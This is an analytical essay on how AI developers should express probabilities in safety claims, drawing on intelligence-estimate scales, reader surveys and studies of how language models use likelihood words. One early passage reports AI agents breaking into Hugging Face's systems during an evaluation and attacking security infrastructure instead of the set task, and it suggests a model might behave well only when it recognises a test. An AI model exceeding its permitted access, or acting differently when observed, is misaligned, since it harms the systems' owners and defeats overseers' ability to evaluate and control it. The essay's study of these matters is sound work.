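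Intelligence analysts have often given only a confidence level for claims of this kind. Treverton (2013), in *CIA Support to Policymakers*, reprinted the main judgments of the 2007 NIE on Iran. In the first, analysts judged with "high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons program in fall 2003. According to the estimate's glossary, high-confidence judgments could still be wrong, but readers could not tell whether the chance of error was 2 percent or 20. In the same estimate, the analysts judged with low confidence that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material. They could evidently put odds on a past event, and AI developers can do the same for a capability that a model may already have.

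Explanations are harder to settle. The Iran estimate stated with high confidence that the halt was primarily a response to international pressure, and later said this was "probably" the reason. Treverton records a competing explanation from Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, who pointed out that the United States had just invaded two of Iran's neighbors. An outsider with full knowledge might find that both the pressure and the invasions mattered, and would then have to ask what "primarily" meant.

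The same difficulty arises with a test that OpenAI designed after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation in July. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, targeted the surrounding security infrastructure in 56 percent of runs when it was supposed to be solving a set task, while Astra never did. These counts are facts, and OpenAI presented them as evidence of better alignment, but a skeptic might propose that Astra recognized the test. If a developer assigns a 70 percent likelihood to its own explanation, readers need to know which alternatives make up the other 30 percent. Researchers can also turn an explanation into a testable prediction. For example, if Astra holds back only when it recognizes a test, it should start targeting the infrastructure when the test is better disguised.

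A forecast of harm depends on people who may not have chosen a target yet and on safeguards that nobody has built. It needs a likelihood and a date, and the confidence level will often be low because there are few comparable events. If the evidence doesn't support any odds, the writer can use Kent's unmodified "possible".

### Words that only sound like odds

Kent objected to phrases such as "serious possibility" partly because "possible" has a second meaning in ordinary speech. It often means a low probability, below 20, 30 or 40 percent, and so comes last in "certain, probable, possible". Kent disliked this meaning but thought it clear enough. He objected more when writers added "serious" or "highly", which raised the probability by an unstated amount. Military attachés ranked the word differently in their scale for grading reports, putting "possibly true" below "probably true" and above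 "doubtful". Kent also warned that readers who meet too many trivial possibilities will miss the ones that call for a contingency plan.

He was nearly as critical of "appears", "suggests" and "indicates", because they don't show who is drawing the inference or how strong it is. If a developer writes that "evaluations suggest the model is safe", a reader may reasonably wonder whether the developer agrees. "Could" is a particular problem for AI because, as Kent noted, it may mean either that an event is possible or that someone has the capability to bring it about. "The model could disable a power grid" might therefore refer to a demonstrated skill or a vague worry.

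### OpenAI's "cannot rule out"

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* said the company "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. The glossary in the 2007 intelligence estimate on Iran, reprinted by Treverton, reserved "we cannot rule out" for an unlikely or remote event with consequences serious enough to mention. An analyst who applied that definition to OpenAI's announcement would have put the odds of Critical capabilities well below even.

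OpenAI did not define the phrase, and journalists interpreted it in different ways. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) called it a "designation", as if the company had classified the model. Tarre (2026) paraphrased it in the headline *OpenAI says Astra may hit critical cyber threshold*. The summary of Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) said Astra had "neared" the threshold, which implies it was still below it. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. Two weeks later, the company said it now believed Astra met it.

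The August wording is close to useless as an estimate. It was consistent with both a 2 percent and a 90 percent chance, and it would have been just as true if later tests had cleared the model. It is also hard to withdraw. If tests show only a lower bound on capability, almost no result would let a developer rule the capability out completely. A company could say the same of every new model, and readers would soon stop paying attention, as Kent feared.

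The phrase works much better as a reason to act. Suppose that a month of stricter controls does 1 unit of harm, and that leaving a Critical model without them would do 50 on average. If the controls would prevent all of that harm, they are worth having whenever the probability that the model is Critical is above 2 percent. A company that puts that probability between 10 and 80 percent can start the controls before it settles on a figure. OpenAI reached its conclusion on the evening of August 6, and by the time it published the next day, it was already tightening network and tool access and pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter controls. The wording also puts the burden on the developer to show that a model is below the threshold, which seems right when a mistake could do great harm.

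Outsiders still could not tell how cautious OpenAI was being. Under OpenAI's framework, work on safeguards starts when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, even before a formal decision. The company may have acted at lower odds than that, or it may already have thought the capability likely and chosen a milder phrase. The framework lists three possible outcomes of an internal review, though it allows for others: the model has crossed the threshold, it has not, or the reviewers need more research. "Cannot rule out" is closest to the third, but OpenAI's response went well beyond more research.

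Developers can also take precautions routinely, so that less depends on how one announcement is worded. Google DeepMind (2025) stated that it applies safeguards as part of ordinary development, before a model reaches its capability thresholds. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before each new stage of use.

OpenAI could have kept its phrase in August and added an estimate by writing, for example, "We are applying stricter controls because we cannot rule out that Astra has reached the Critical level. Our full evaluation, due by September 1, will probably find that it has. We have low confidence in this judgment because our test results are preliminary." (The odds and the deadline are invented.) The company could have acted just as quickly, and readers would have had a claim to check.

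The September statement combined a judgment with a decision. OpenAI's designation of Astra as Critical was a fact once the company made it, but its belief that Astra met the threshold was still a judgment, supported by far better evidence than in August. OpenAI reported that in tests led by experts, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks. This is strong evidence about those targets, but the threshold refers to "many" critical systems, and OpenAI didn't state how confident it was in extending these results to that claim. "We now believe" would mean only about 63 to 87 percent on Kent's table, and OpenAI may well have meant something stronger.

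### Rewriting a claim about biological weapons

"The model poses low risk of helping novices build a biological weapon" sounds specific, but the imaginary outsider would have several questions about it. She would need to know who counts as a novice, how much help matters, and whether "low" describes the chance of an attack or also its size. The OpenAI framework answers some of these. It defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and measures the model's help against the tools available in 2021. It counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injury, or when the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. With similar definitions, a developer could replace the sentence with three claims about a hypothetical Model X:

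1. In a controlled trial that ends by June 30, 2027, novices who use Model X with its refusals removed will complete a fixed set of harmless laboratory tasks at less than twice the rate of novices who have only 2021 tools.
2. In a six-week test that ends by the same date, none of 50 outside testers will get the released version to answer more than 5 of 100 restricted questions correctly.
3. By December 31, 2028, no novice will have killed or gravely injured 1,000 or more people with a known biological agent that he made with Model X's help.

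The numbers are invented, and a developer would have to defend each one. "Less than twice the rate", for instance, reflects a decision about how much extra help is acceptable. All three claims can be given both a likelihood and a confidence label. Once the trial is over, the first claim becomes a measured result, and only the inference from harmless tasks to weapons still needs labels.

Much of the original meaning is lost in that inference. The trial covers laboratory work, while OpenAI's own tests cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of an agent. None of the claims covers newly designed agents, attackers with more training or attacks that injure 900 people. The 2021 baseline also matters, because a model may offer a lot more than the tools of that year but nothing beyond what rival models already provide. Anthropic's single rating for marginal and absolute risk obscured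 the same difference. An outsider with full knowledge could settle the third claim, but real investigators might never learn which model an attacker used. The developer could let an official inquiry decide whether the claim was true, but the claim would then be about what the inquiry finds.

The Iran estimate shows the harm such narrowing can do. A footnote defined "nuclear weapons program" to cover weapon design and covert work on uranium, and to exclude Iran's declared civil enrichment. This made the claim that the program had halted much easier to settle. According to Treverton, the finding held up, and intelligence officials repeated it through early 2012. But policymakers wanted to know how worried they should be about Iran's nuclear activities as a whole, and the supply of enriched material would determine how soon Iran could have a bomb. When the White House released the main judgments,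 the footnote played no part in the public debate. President Bush later wrote that momentum for new sanctions had faded. Treverton concluded that the analysts should have answered the broader question, or at least opened with a prominent warning about what they had left out.

A developer could do both by keeping an overall judgment about biological risk above the three claims and listing the omissions beside it. Stephen Hadley, Bush's national security adviser, suggested a pie chart that might help. As Treverton describes it, the pie represents everything the government would like to know about an issue. Each slice is sized by its importance and marked to show what the agencies did and did not know. For Iran, the slice for weapon design would have been smaller than the one for enrichment. For Model X, the slices for newly designed agents and trained attackers would be blank, even if the developer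 had labeled its three claims about novices well.

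## Choosing a likelihood word or a number

Once a claim is definite, its author has to say how likely it is. Large organizations usually take their likelihood words from an official scale. Besides ICD 203 and the PHIA yardstick, the best-known scale comes from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science for governments. The table lists each scale's main terms in order.

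| ICD 203 | PHIA yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance, 1–5% | remote chance, up to 5% | exceptionally unlikely, 0–1% |
| very unlikely, 5–20% | highly unlikely, 10–20% | very unlikely, 0–10% |
| unlikely, 20–45% | unlikely, 25–35% | unlikely, 0–33% |
| roughly even chance, 45–55% | realistic possibility, 40% to just under 50% | about as likely as not, 33–66% |
| likely, 55–80% | likely or probable, 55–75% | likely, 66–100% |
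| very likely, 80–95% | highly likely, 80–90% | very likely, 90–100% |
| almost certain, 95–99% | almost certain, 95% or more | virtually certain, 99–100% |

The PHIA bands are the ones the UK's National Cyber Security Centre printed in its 2024 assessment of AI and cyberattacks. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) lists most of the IPCC's bands and an extra term, "more likely than not", for anything above 50 percent.

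The same word can mean different odds on different scales. An 85 percent chance is "very likely" under ICD 203 but "likely" under the IPCC scale. A 40 percent chance is "unlikely" under ICD 203, a "realistic possibility" on the UK intelligence scale and "about as likely as not" under the IPCC scale. An AI developer who writes "very unlikely" without naming a scale could mean a chance of up to 10 percent or up to 20 percent.

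A likelihood phrase can also change meaning within one country. Dhami (2018), in *Towards an Evidence-Based Approach to Communicating Uncertainty in Intelligence Analysis*, describes an earlier British scale, issued by Defence Intelligence in 2012, on which a "realistic possibility" meant 25 to 50 percent. A reader who learned the phrase then would now guess too low a probability.

The PHIA yardstick has six gaps of five percentage points each, which leaves 30 percent of the range without a word. An analyst who gives a safeguard a 22 percent chance of failing has to round to "highly unlikely" or "unlikely", and one who thinks the odds are exactly even has no term to use. But the gaps also keep neighboring terms apart, which may prevent some arguments over borderline cases.

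The IPCC's likelihood bands overlap. An event with a 0.5 percent chance is "exceptionally unlikely", "very unlikely" and "unlikely" at once. Wintle and colleagues point out that readers can't easily tell whether "likely" stops at 90 percent, where "very likely" begins, or runs to 100. The IPCC intends it to run to 100.

Apart from their shared endpoints, the bands in ICD 203 have neither problem, but they vary in width from 4 to 25 percentage points. Dhami recommends equal widths, so that analysts can be as precise in the middle of the scale as at the ends. Equal widths seem wrong for safety claims, because the difference between 1 and 5 percent usually matters far more to a decision about a catastrophe than the difference between 61 and 65 percent. If anything, the scale needs more terms at the bottom, since it has none for probabilities under 1 percent.

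### How people interpret the words

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published in 1964 in the same issue of the CIA's journal as Kent's essay, surveyed 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers from the White House, the State Department and the Pentagon. They matched 41 expressions to percentages in steps of ten. Sixteen of the expressions met Wark's standard for consensus, which was that at least 70 percent of the answers fell within 10 points of the most common one.

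| Expression | Analysts' most common answer | Analysts within 10 points of it |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certainly | 90% | 99% |
| Probably | 75% | 90% |
| Likely | 70% | 83% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 80% |
| Might | 50% | 66% |
| Suggests | 60% | 58% |
| Believe | 70% | 55% |
| Possibly | 50% | 53% |
| Serious possibility | 60% | 49% |

The results support Kent on most points. Analysts largely agreed about "probably" and "unlikely", and disagreed about the verbs and the varieties of "possible" that he distrusted. For "serious possibility", the phrase from the 1951 Yugoslavia estimate, most answers lay between 25 and 95 percent. Policy officers tended to give lower odds than analysts. For "highly likely", for example, they gave 80 percent and analysts gave 90. But for "serious possibility" their most common answer was 70 percent, and the analysts' was 60. The survey was informal, and Wark thought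 that many people who disliked numerical definitions had probably not replied.

*Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* cites several reviews which found that each person is fairly consistent about what a likelihood word means, but that people differ a lot from one another. One reader may always take "likely" to mean at least 50 percent, and another at least 75. A writer can't discover these differences by rereading a draft. This may be why the members of Kent's Board could all approve a phrase without noticing that they disagreed.

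Official scales have not made analysts agree either. Dhami showed 26 analysts from a UK intelligence organization circles that were partly black and partly grey, and asked them to describe in words the chance that a spinning pointer would land on black. The analysts used 145 phrases, even after she merged close variants. They used "unlikely" for chances from 10 to 40 percent, "likely" for 60 to 80, and "possible" for anything from 10 to 60. Nobody wrote "roughly even chance" or "realistic possibility", which their own and allied agencies had adopted for the middle of the scale. The odds in this test were known, unlike those in most intelligence questions, so it shows which words analysts choose but not how well they judge likelihood.

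In a 2015 experiment that Dhami helped design and later summarized, Ho and colleagues gave 61 Canadian and British analysts phrases from the official scales and asked how well each of eleven percentages, from 0 to 100, could replace each phrase. The analysts ranked the phrases in about the official order but attached different numbers to them. They also gave nearly the same odds for "very likely" as for "almost certain", and for "remote chance" as for "very unlikely". ICD 203 now places the terms in each pair in separate bands, so the scale includes distinctions that some trained analysts don't make.

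The odds readers assign to a likelihood word also depend on the event it describes. Dhami reports an experiment by Mandel in which analysts and students gave a probability phrase higher odds when it described a military operation failing than when it described one succeeding. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people assign higher odds to a phrase when the event is common than when it is rare, and, among equally common events, when the consequences are more severe. An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented, which would tend to lower the odds readers assign, and severe, which would tend to raise them, so it is hard to predict how a reader will interpret "unlikely" in a risk report.

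### A scale in the appendix or a number in the sentence

Organizations usually try to solve the problem by printing their scale in a box or an appendix. Wintle and colleagues tested how well that works for ICD 203. They showed eight sentences from real US intelligence reports to 924 members of the public, just over half of them Australian. One sentence stated that the situation in Afghanistan would "very likely" continue to deteriorate. For each sentence, participants gave their lowest, best and highest estimates of the probability the writers had in mind.

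Some participants saw only the words. Others could open the full scale through a link or see the band by hovering over the phrase. The last group saw the band in brackets next to the phrase, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)".

| Format | Average overlap between the reader's range and the official band | Best estimates inside the official band |
|---|---|---|
| Words only | 32% | 59% |
| Link to the scale | 39% | 64% |
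| Band appears under the mouse | 40% | 65% |
| Band in brackets | 66% | 82% |

The overlap figures exaggerate readers' confusion. Overlap is the part two ranges share divided by the whole span they cover, so a reader who took "likely" to mean 60 to 70 percent would score only 40 percent, even though that range lies entirely inside the official band. The column of best estimates is probably a better guide. By that measure, a link to the scale corrected about one misreading in eight, and brackets corrected more than half.

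Only 47 percent of readers with a link to the scale clicked it, and on average they did so for two of the eight sentences. Even among those who opened the scale, the average overlap rose only to 44 percent, so they may have forgotten the bands or preferred their own meanings.

Wintle and colleagues recount that Budescu and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern with sentences from IPCC reports. In one experiment, the average overlap was 18.5 percent for people given a link to the scale and 33.6 percent for those who saw numbers in brackets. In another, printing the scale did not help. The share of best estimates inside the official band was 21 percent with no scale, 19 percent with a scale and 30 percent with numbers in brackets. Participants put "unlikely" at 44 percent on average and "likely" at 54, so they barely distinguished two words with opposite meanings. Wintle and colleagues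 partly blame these results on the IPCC's overlapping bands, which seems fair because their own participants did much better with ICD 203.

In the climate studies, participants' views on climate change also correlated with the probabilities they assigned to the same words, whereas Wintle and colleagues found no link between political orientation and best estimates for the intelligence sentences. People already argue about AI risk along partisan and professional lines, so readers could easily take a vague word in a safety document as confirming what they already believe.

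Readers had the most trouble with negative words. In the experiment on ICD 203, their best estimates varied far more for "unlikely" and "very unlikely" (a standard deviation of about 21 points) than for "likely" and "very likely" (about 13). On average, they took "unlikely" to mean 29 percent in the intelligence sentences and 22 percent when they saw the word alone. Few would expect it to cover a 44 percent chance, as it does under ICD 203. Safety authors often need these words, because most of their claims are that something bad will probably not happen.

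The order of the word and the number also matters, because readers seem to give most weight to whichever comes first. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes a study by Jenkins and colleagues that compared "unlikely [20% chance]" with "20% chance [unlikely]". When the word came first, people more often thought of outcomes at the very end of the possible range or beyond it. When the number came first, their answers fell about evenly on either side of the correct one.

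### The dispute over numbers

A number in brackets helps so much that an author might consider dropping the word, but few intelligence analysts have ever wanted to. Dhami cites a study by Friedman and Zeckhauser, which found that only 4 percent of 379 declassified NIEs from 1964 to 1994 contained numerical odds. The analysts' reasons resemble those of Kent's poets. Dhami reports that analysts in a Canadian unit found it hard to calculate a probability for a situation that would never recur. They also feared that a number would convey false precision and that managers would use the numbers to grade them.

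A better argument for words is that people's numerical estimates are often poor. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* favors numbers for specific outcomes but acknowledges that intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident and can break basic rules, for instance by making two events together more likely than one of them alone. When such an estimate is given as a number, a reader may think it was calculated.

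That danger is greater for AI than for foreign policy, because system cards are full of measured percentages. A reader who has just seen a refusal rate could easily mistake "a 90 percent chance that the safeguards will hold" for another test result.

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) tried stating likelihoods as numbers in 1976. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the idea to General Daniel Graham, who had worked under Kent and later had Kent's table printed inside the cover of the agency's estimates. Graham and his colleague General Samuel Wilson thought that if weather forecasters could use percentages, intelligence analysts could do better too. Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, was the main person pushing for the change because he was tired of phrases such as "it is believed".

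From January 1976, analysts put two labels on judgments in selected publications, a percentage for the probability that the judgment was valid and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the source material. The agency then surveyed 750 readers, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, which they felt made briefings more credible, but had little enthusiasm for the letters. In July the agency extended the percentages to all major judgments in its short intelligence notices and dropped the letters.

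The percentages lasted until at least August 1977 and probably continued in some form for two more years. Marchio found no document explaining why they ended. Ellsworth left in January 1977, and Wilson, by then the agency's director, left seven months later. The next permanent director had already doubted that expressing uncertainty explicitly "could be done or would be useful". Few readers seem to have objected when the percentages ended, and interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence that year found little concern about the traditional wording. Don Mathis, an analyst who had written some of the notices, recalled that percentages did not always work well, because some analysts lacked training and the agency did not consistently check whether their judgments came true.

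The trial therefore shows that an agency can put numbers on routine judgments for more than a year, and that many readers who answer a survey will approve. It doesn't show that the numbers were accurate or that they improved any decisions. Like Kent's table, the numbers depended on a few enthusiasts, but this time the enthusiasts had the authority to impose them.

Later experience weakens some of the objections. Barnes, whose Canadian unit put numbers beside its probability words from 2004 to 2011, reported that analysts resisted at first, got used to it, and began to pay more attention to their estimates. This is limited evidence, because Barnes was describing his own reform. Wark's survey offers some support from an earlier generation. Of the 303 people who returned the questionnaire, only one rejected numerical equivalents for every expression.

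Numerical estimates need not imply false precision. An ICD 203 term already stands for a band of probabilities, so an analyst who writes the band beside the word claims nothing extra. If the evidence supports only a rough estimate, the analyst can give a wide range. Using words alone doesn't make an analyst less overconfident, but it does make overconfidence harder to detect. That may suit an analyst who fears being graded or a developer who wants to release a product, but it doesn't help the reader.

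Rounding a judgment to a verbal band can also lose information. People usually produce only five or six probability terms when asked, but Wintle and colleagues note evidence that forecasters can accurately distinguish nine to twelve levels of probability on questions like those that intelligence analysts face. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), Friedman and colleagues rounded a large collection of forecasts from a geopolitical tournament to bands like those behind common probability words, including the terms in ICD 203, and the forecasts became less accurate. Those forecasters received scores and answered questions that were settled fairly soon. People who make safety claims seldom have either advantage, so their finer distinctions may carry less information.

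Even a rough distinction can change a decision, though. Suppose an extra safeguard costs $1 million and would prevent a $3 million loss. It is worth buying if the chance of the loss is above one third. A safety team that puts the chance at 22 percent should not buy it, and one that puts it at 43 percent should, but under ICD 203 both would write "unlikely".

### How language models read and use the words

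Language models now help people write, summarize and grade safety documents, so how they interpret these words matters too. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026), the largest recent comparison, asked 19 models to convert eleven expressions into percentages. Taken together, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do. They tended to give higher percentages than people, except for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". The largest difference was for "possible", at about 51 percent for models and 37 for people. If a model uses "unlikely" in the same way when it writes, a human reader will tend to infer a lower probability than the model would give for the word.

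The researchers also tested whether each model used likelihood words consistently. They gave it a percentage, asked for a word, and later asked what percentage that word represented. GPT-5.5's answer differed from the original percentage by about 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Four small models were off by more than 25 points, a larger error than if they had answered 50 percent every time. A developer who plans to grade thousands of statements with a small, cheap model should check its consistency first.

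Asking a model to explain its answers usually made them steadier but occasionally made them absurd. GPT-5.4 nano sometimes reversed the scale, and in one explanation it gave "impossible" a 90 percent chance. Petridis and colleagues used only one wording for each question and took their human figures from a synthesis of much older studies, so the smaller differences between models and people may not mean much.

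*An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) found that GPT-4's answers differed from human ones for 12 of 17 likelihood expressions. *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (Belem, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 10 models matched the typical human answers better than individual people did. These findings can both be right, because the first study tested for any statistical difference and found some as small as 5 points, while people differ from one another by much more than that.

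Belem and colleagues also found that models' estimates of another person's belief depended on whether the statement was true, a problem that matters more for safety work. They told models that a named person considered a statement "likely" or "possible" and asked how probable that person thought it was. The models' own beliefs should not have affected the answers, but the six best models gave answers that were 7 points lower on average for false statements than for true ones, and the difference reached 49.5 points for "possible". The effect was much smaller in people.

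The researchers had seen something similar when they asked ChatGPT to write headlines. When scientists called it "probable" that human activity drives climate change, ChatGPT wrote that they "conclude" it does. When scientists called a link between vaccines and autism "probable", ChatGPT wrote of a "possible link". A model that summarizes a risk report could strengthen or weaken the authors' judgments in the same way, depending on what it learned about AI risk in training, and someone who read only the summary couldn't tell.

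A model may also interpret likelihood words as people do but use them differently. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer science questions and attach a probability phrase to each answer. They then calculated the probability for each phrase that best predicted whether the answers were correct. "Almost certain" came out at 68 percent, against 92 percent in human ratings, and "very likely" at 36 percent, against 85.

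GPT-4o is an old model, and the comparison covers one set of questions. The value for "likely" was zero, perhaps only because the model seldom used the word. Duan and colleagues found that values fitted to one model worked reasonably well for others, so the mismatch is probably not unique to GPT-4o. The exact numbers still should not be reused.

One remedy is to separate the estimate from the wording. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes a method that links a model's confidence to hedging phrases, using a table of how people interpret those phrases. A safety team can more simply ask the model for a number and choose the matching word from a fixed scale. The team can also tell the model to copy probability terms exactly when summarizing a document, and check that it did.

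### Word, range, number or a combination

A likelihood word alone is the weakest choice, even with a scale in the appendix. It is defensible when the decision would be the same anywhere in the range of probabilities the word covers, or when the author has to match the style of an older document. In either case, the author should at least name the scale.

Putting the official band in brackets after the word is much better and takes almost no extra effort, but the reader can't tell whether "unlikely (20–45%)" gives the author's own range or just the definition of the word. An author who believes the chance is between 35 and 45 percent should print those numbers, since readers least expect "unlikely" to mean the upper part of its band.

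For most safety claims, the best form is probably the author's own numerical range, followed by a word from a named scale. The number comes first because readers give it more weight there, and the word helps readers who skim or are uncomfortable with percentages. The author should also state that the number is a judgment. For the test of Model X's safeguards described earlier, a developer could write: "We estimate a 10 to 15 percent chance (very unlikely on the ICD 203 scale) that, by June 30, 2027, at least one of the 50 outside testers will get the released version to answer more than 5 of the 100 restricted questions correctly. This is our evaluation team's judgment and not a measured failure rate."

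A single figure, such as 12 percent, is useful when someone will score the forecast later or use it in a calculation. A developer who calculates a rating by multiplying its parts, as Anthropic did in August, needs numbers for the intermediate steps, even if the summary gives only a range.

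## Labeling very small probabilities

The ICD 203 scale can express a 10 to 15 percent chance that testers get past a safeguard, but usually not the chance of a catastrophe. Its lowest terms, "almost no chance" and "remote", cover 1 to 5 percent, and the next band, "very unlikely", covers 5 to 20 percent. A reader who used the scale to interpret Anthropic's "very low" risk of catastrophe could infer odds of 1 in 20, or even 1 in 5, which no developer would call low for an event that might kill thousands of people.

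The missing terms probably matter less in ordinary intelligence work, where analysts can seldom tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance. Under ODNI's standards, analyzing alternatives is particularly important when "low probability events could produce high-impact results". But an analyst who does this and estimates a probability of 1 in 1,000 has no official term for it.

Suppose a model could contribute to a disaster costing $100 billion. Its developer can release it as is, spend $20 million on safeguards that would halve the chance of disaster, or cancel the release and lose $1 billion in revenue. (These figures are invented.) The expected cost of each choice is the money spent or lost, plus $100 billion multiplied by the probability of disaster under that choice.

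| Chance of disaster | Release as is | Add safeguards | Cancel | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | $5 billion | $2.52 billion | $1 billion | Cancel |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $70 million | $1 billion | Add safeguards |
| 1 in 100,000 | $1 million | $20.5 million | $1 billion | Release as is |

A developer could describe all three chances as "very low", but ICD 203 has a term only for the largest. That term, the lowest band, is too broad here because it covers probabilities on both sides of about 2 percent, where canceling becomes the cheapest choice. The safeguards become worth buying at 1 in 2,500, far below the band. Someone who gives a disaster more weight than its average cost would act at lower probabilities, but would still need to know roughly how small the probability is.

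### Scales built for rare events

The IPCC has an extra term, "extremely unlikely", for anything up to 5 percent, but its lowest term, "exceptionally unlikely", covers everything from 0 to 1 percent. The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious emergencies the country might face, divides that range in two. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*, written for the 2023 edition, explains that the probabilities in each band are about five times those in the band below. The top band starts at 25 percent because all the risks on the list are fairly unlikely. Staffordshire Prepared's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), a local version for emergency planners, names each band.

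| Chance | ICD 203 | IPCC (narrowest term) | Staffordshire's name for the UK band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | very unlikely | very unlikely | high |
| 3% | almost no chance | extremely unlikely | medium |
| 0.5% | no term | exceptionally unlikely | low |
| 0.1% (1 in 1,000) | no term | exceptionally unlikely | very low |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | no term | exceptionally unlikely | very low |

An American intelligence analyst would call an 8 percent chance "very unlikely", while a British emergency planner would call it "high". Both labels are reasonable, because the planner is comparing the event with other disasters. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), for example, rates the chance of a pandemic from an unknown pathogen as "High", at 5 to 25 percent. AI developers seem to use "low" more the way planners do, but readers can't be sure unless the developer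 names a scale.

The UK scale's lowest band is still too wide for some AI claims. It includes both 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000, which led to different decisions in the example above. A safety claim about a small probability also needs to state the period it covers. The UK government estimates the chance of accidents and natural hazards over five years but that of malicious acts over two, because malicious threats change faster. At a constant rate, a 3 percent chance over two years would be about 7 percent over five, enough to move a risk up a band.

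The UK government does not put AI itself on this scale. It classes AI as a chronic risk, a continuous challenge that does gradual damage, and assesses it by a separate method. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records that in February a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. Dan Jarvis, the minister responsible, pointed to AI's listing as a chronic risk. That category suits slow effects on jobs or public trust better than a sudden loss of control, which would be the kind of discrete emergency the scale is for.

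Aviation rules have labels for much smaller probabilities. In the US regulation, reproduced in Syfert's *14 C.F.R. § 25.4*, a "remote" failure is one that a typical airplane will never have, though it may happen several times across many airplanes of the same type. An "extremely remote" failure may happen a few times in the combined life of all airplanes of that type. According to *AC 25.1309-1*, an article on the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, "remote" corresponds to at most 1 in 100,000 per flight hour, "extremely remote" to 1 in 10 million and "extremely improbable" to 1 in a billion. A developer who used "remote" would have to explain whether it meant the aviation probability or the 1 to 5 percent of ICD 203.

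The unit of a very small probability, such as per conversation or per day, matters as much as the number. If people held a billion conversations a day with a model, a failure that occurred once in a billion conversations would happen about once a day.

Nuclear regulators usually express risk per year. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the UK considers a risk of death unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, has a goal of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for damage to a reactor's core. EPRI, a power-industry research institute, gives the objective for a large early release of radioactivity as 1 in 100,000 per year. These figures are targets rather than definitions of likelihood terms, but they suggest a simple way to extend a likelihood scale.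 Below 1 percent, an author can replace the words with a range in powers of ten, such as "between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per year".

Engineers also grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) lists the four grades, called Safety Integrity Levels. The weakest grade allows failure 1 to 10 percent of the time, and the strongest allows 0.001 to 0.01 percent. A safeguard with "almost no chance" of failing under ICD 203 would meet only the weakest grade. GPT-6 Astra's refusals would also meet only that grade, since they failed 8.5 percent of the time in OpenAI's test of attempts to trick the model, although OpenAI designed those requests to be hard to refuse.

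### How likely and how bad

The word "risk" combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity, but aviation regulators keep the two separate. CustomsMobile's copy of the US regulation defines a "catastrophic" failure as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the airplane, and lists the probability terms separately. The guidance connects the two lists by requiring worse failures to be rarer. The UK register also plots likelihood and impact on separate axes. Its guide describes a national power outage as much less likely than a future pandemic but equally catastrophic.

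Multiplying likelihood by severity loses this information. A 1 in 10 chance of 100 deaths and a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths both come to 10 expected deaths. A country could prepare hospitals for the smaller disaster, but might never recover from the larger one. Khlaaf and Myers West write that Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis, associated decisions based only on expected harm with autocratic governments. Starr thought democracies also had to consider how the public sees different kinds of risk.

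A likelihood also means little until the author states how bad the event must be to count. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, defines catastrophic risk by events with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm starts at thousands of casualties. ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security* describes "catastrophic" events in an earlier UK register as those with more than 1,000 deaths and damage in the tens of billions of pounds. The same model could easily have a "low" chance of causing a catastrophe under OpenAI's definition and a much higher one under California's.

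The UK register fixes the severity of each risk by describing a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which leaves out highly unlikely extremes. For AI, people often most want to know about those extremes. A developer can cover them by giving a likelihood for more than one level of harm. For Model X, the hypothetical model from earlier, the developer might estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills at least 50 people by the end of 2028, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of one that kills at least 1,000.

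### Thresholds and models proposed for AI

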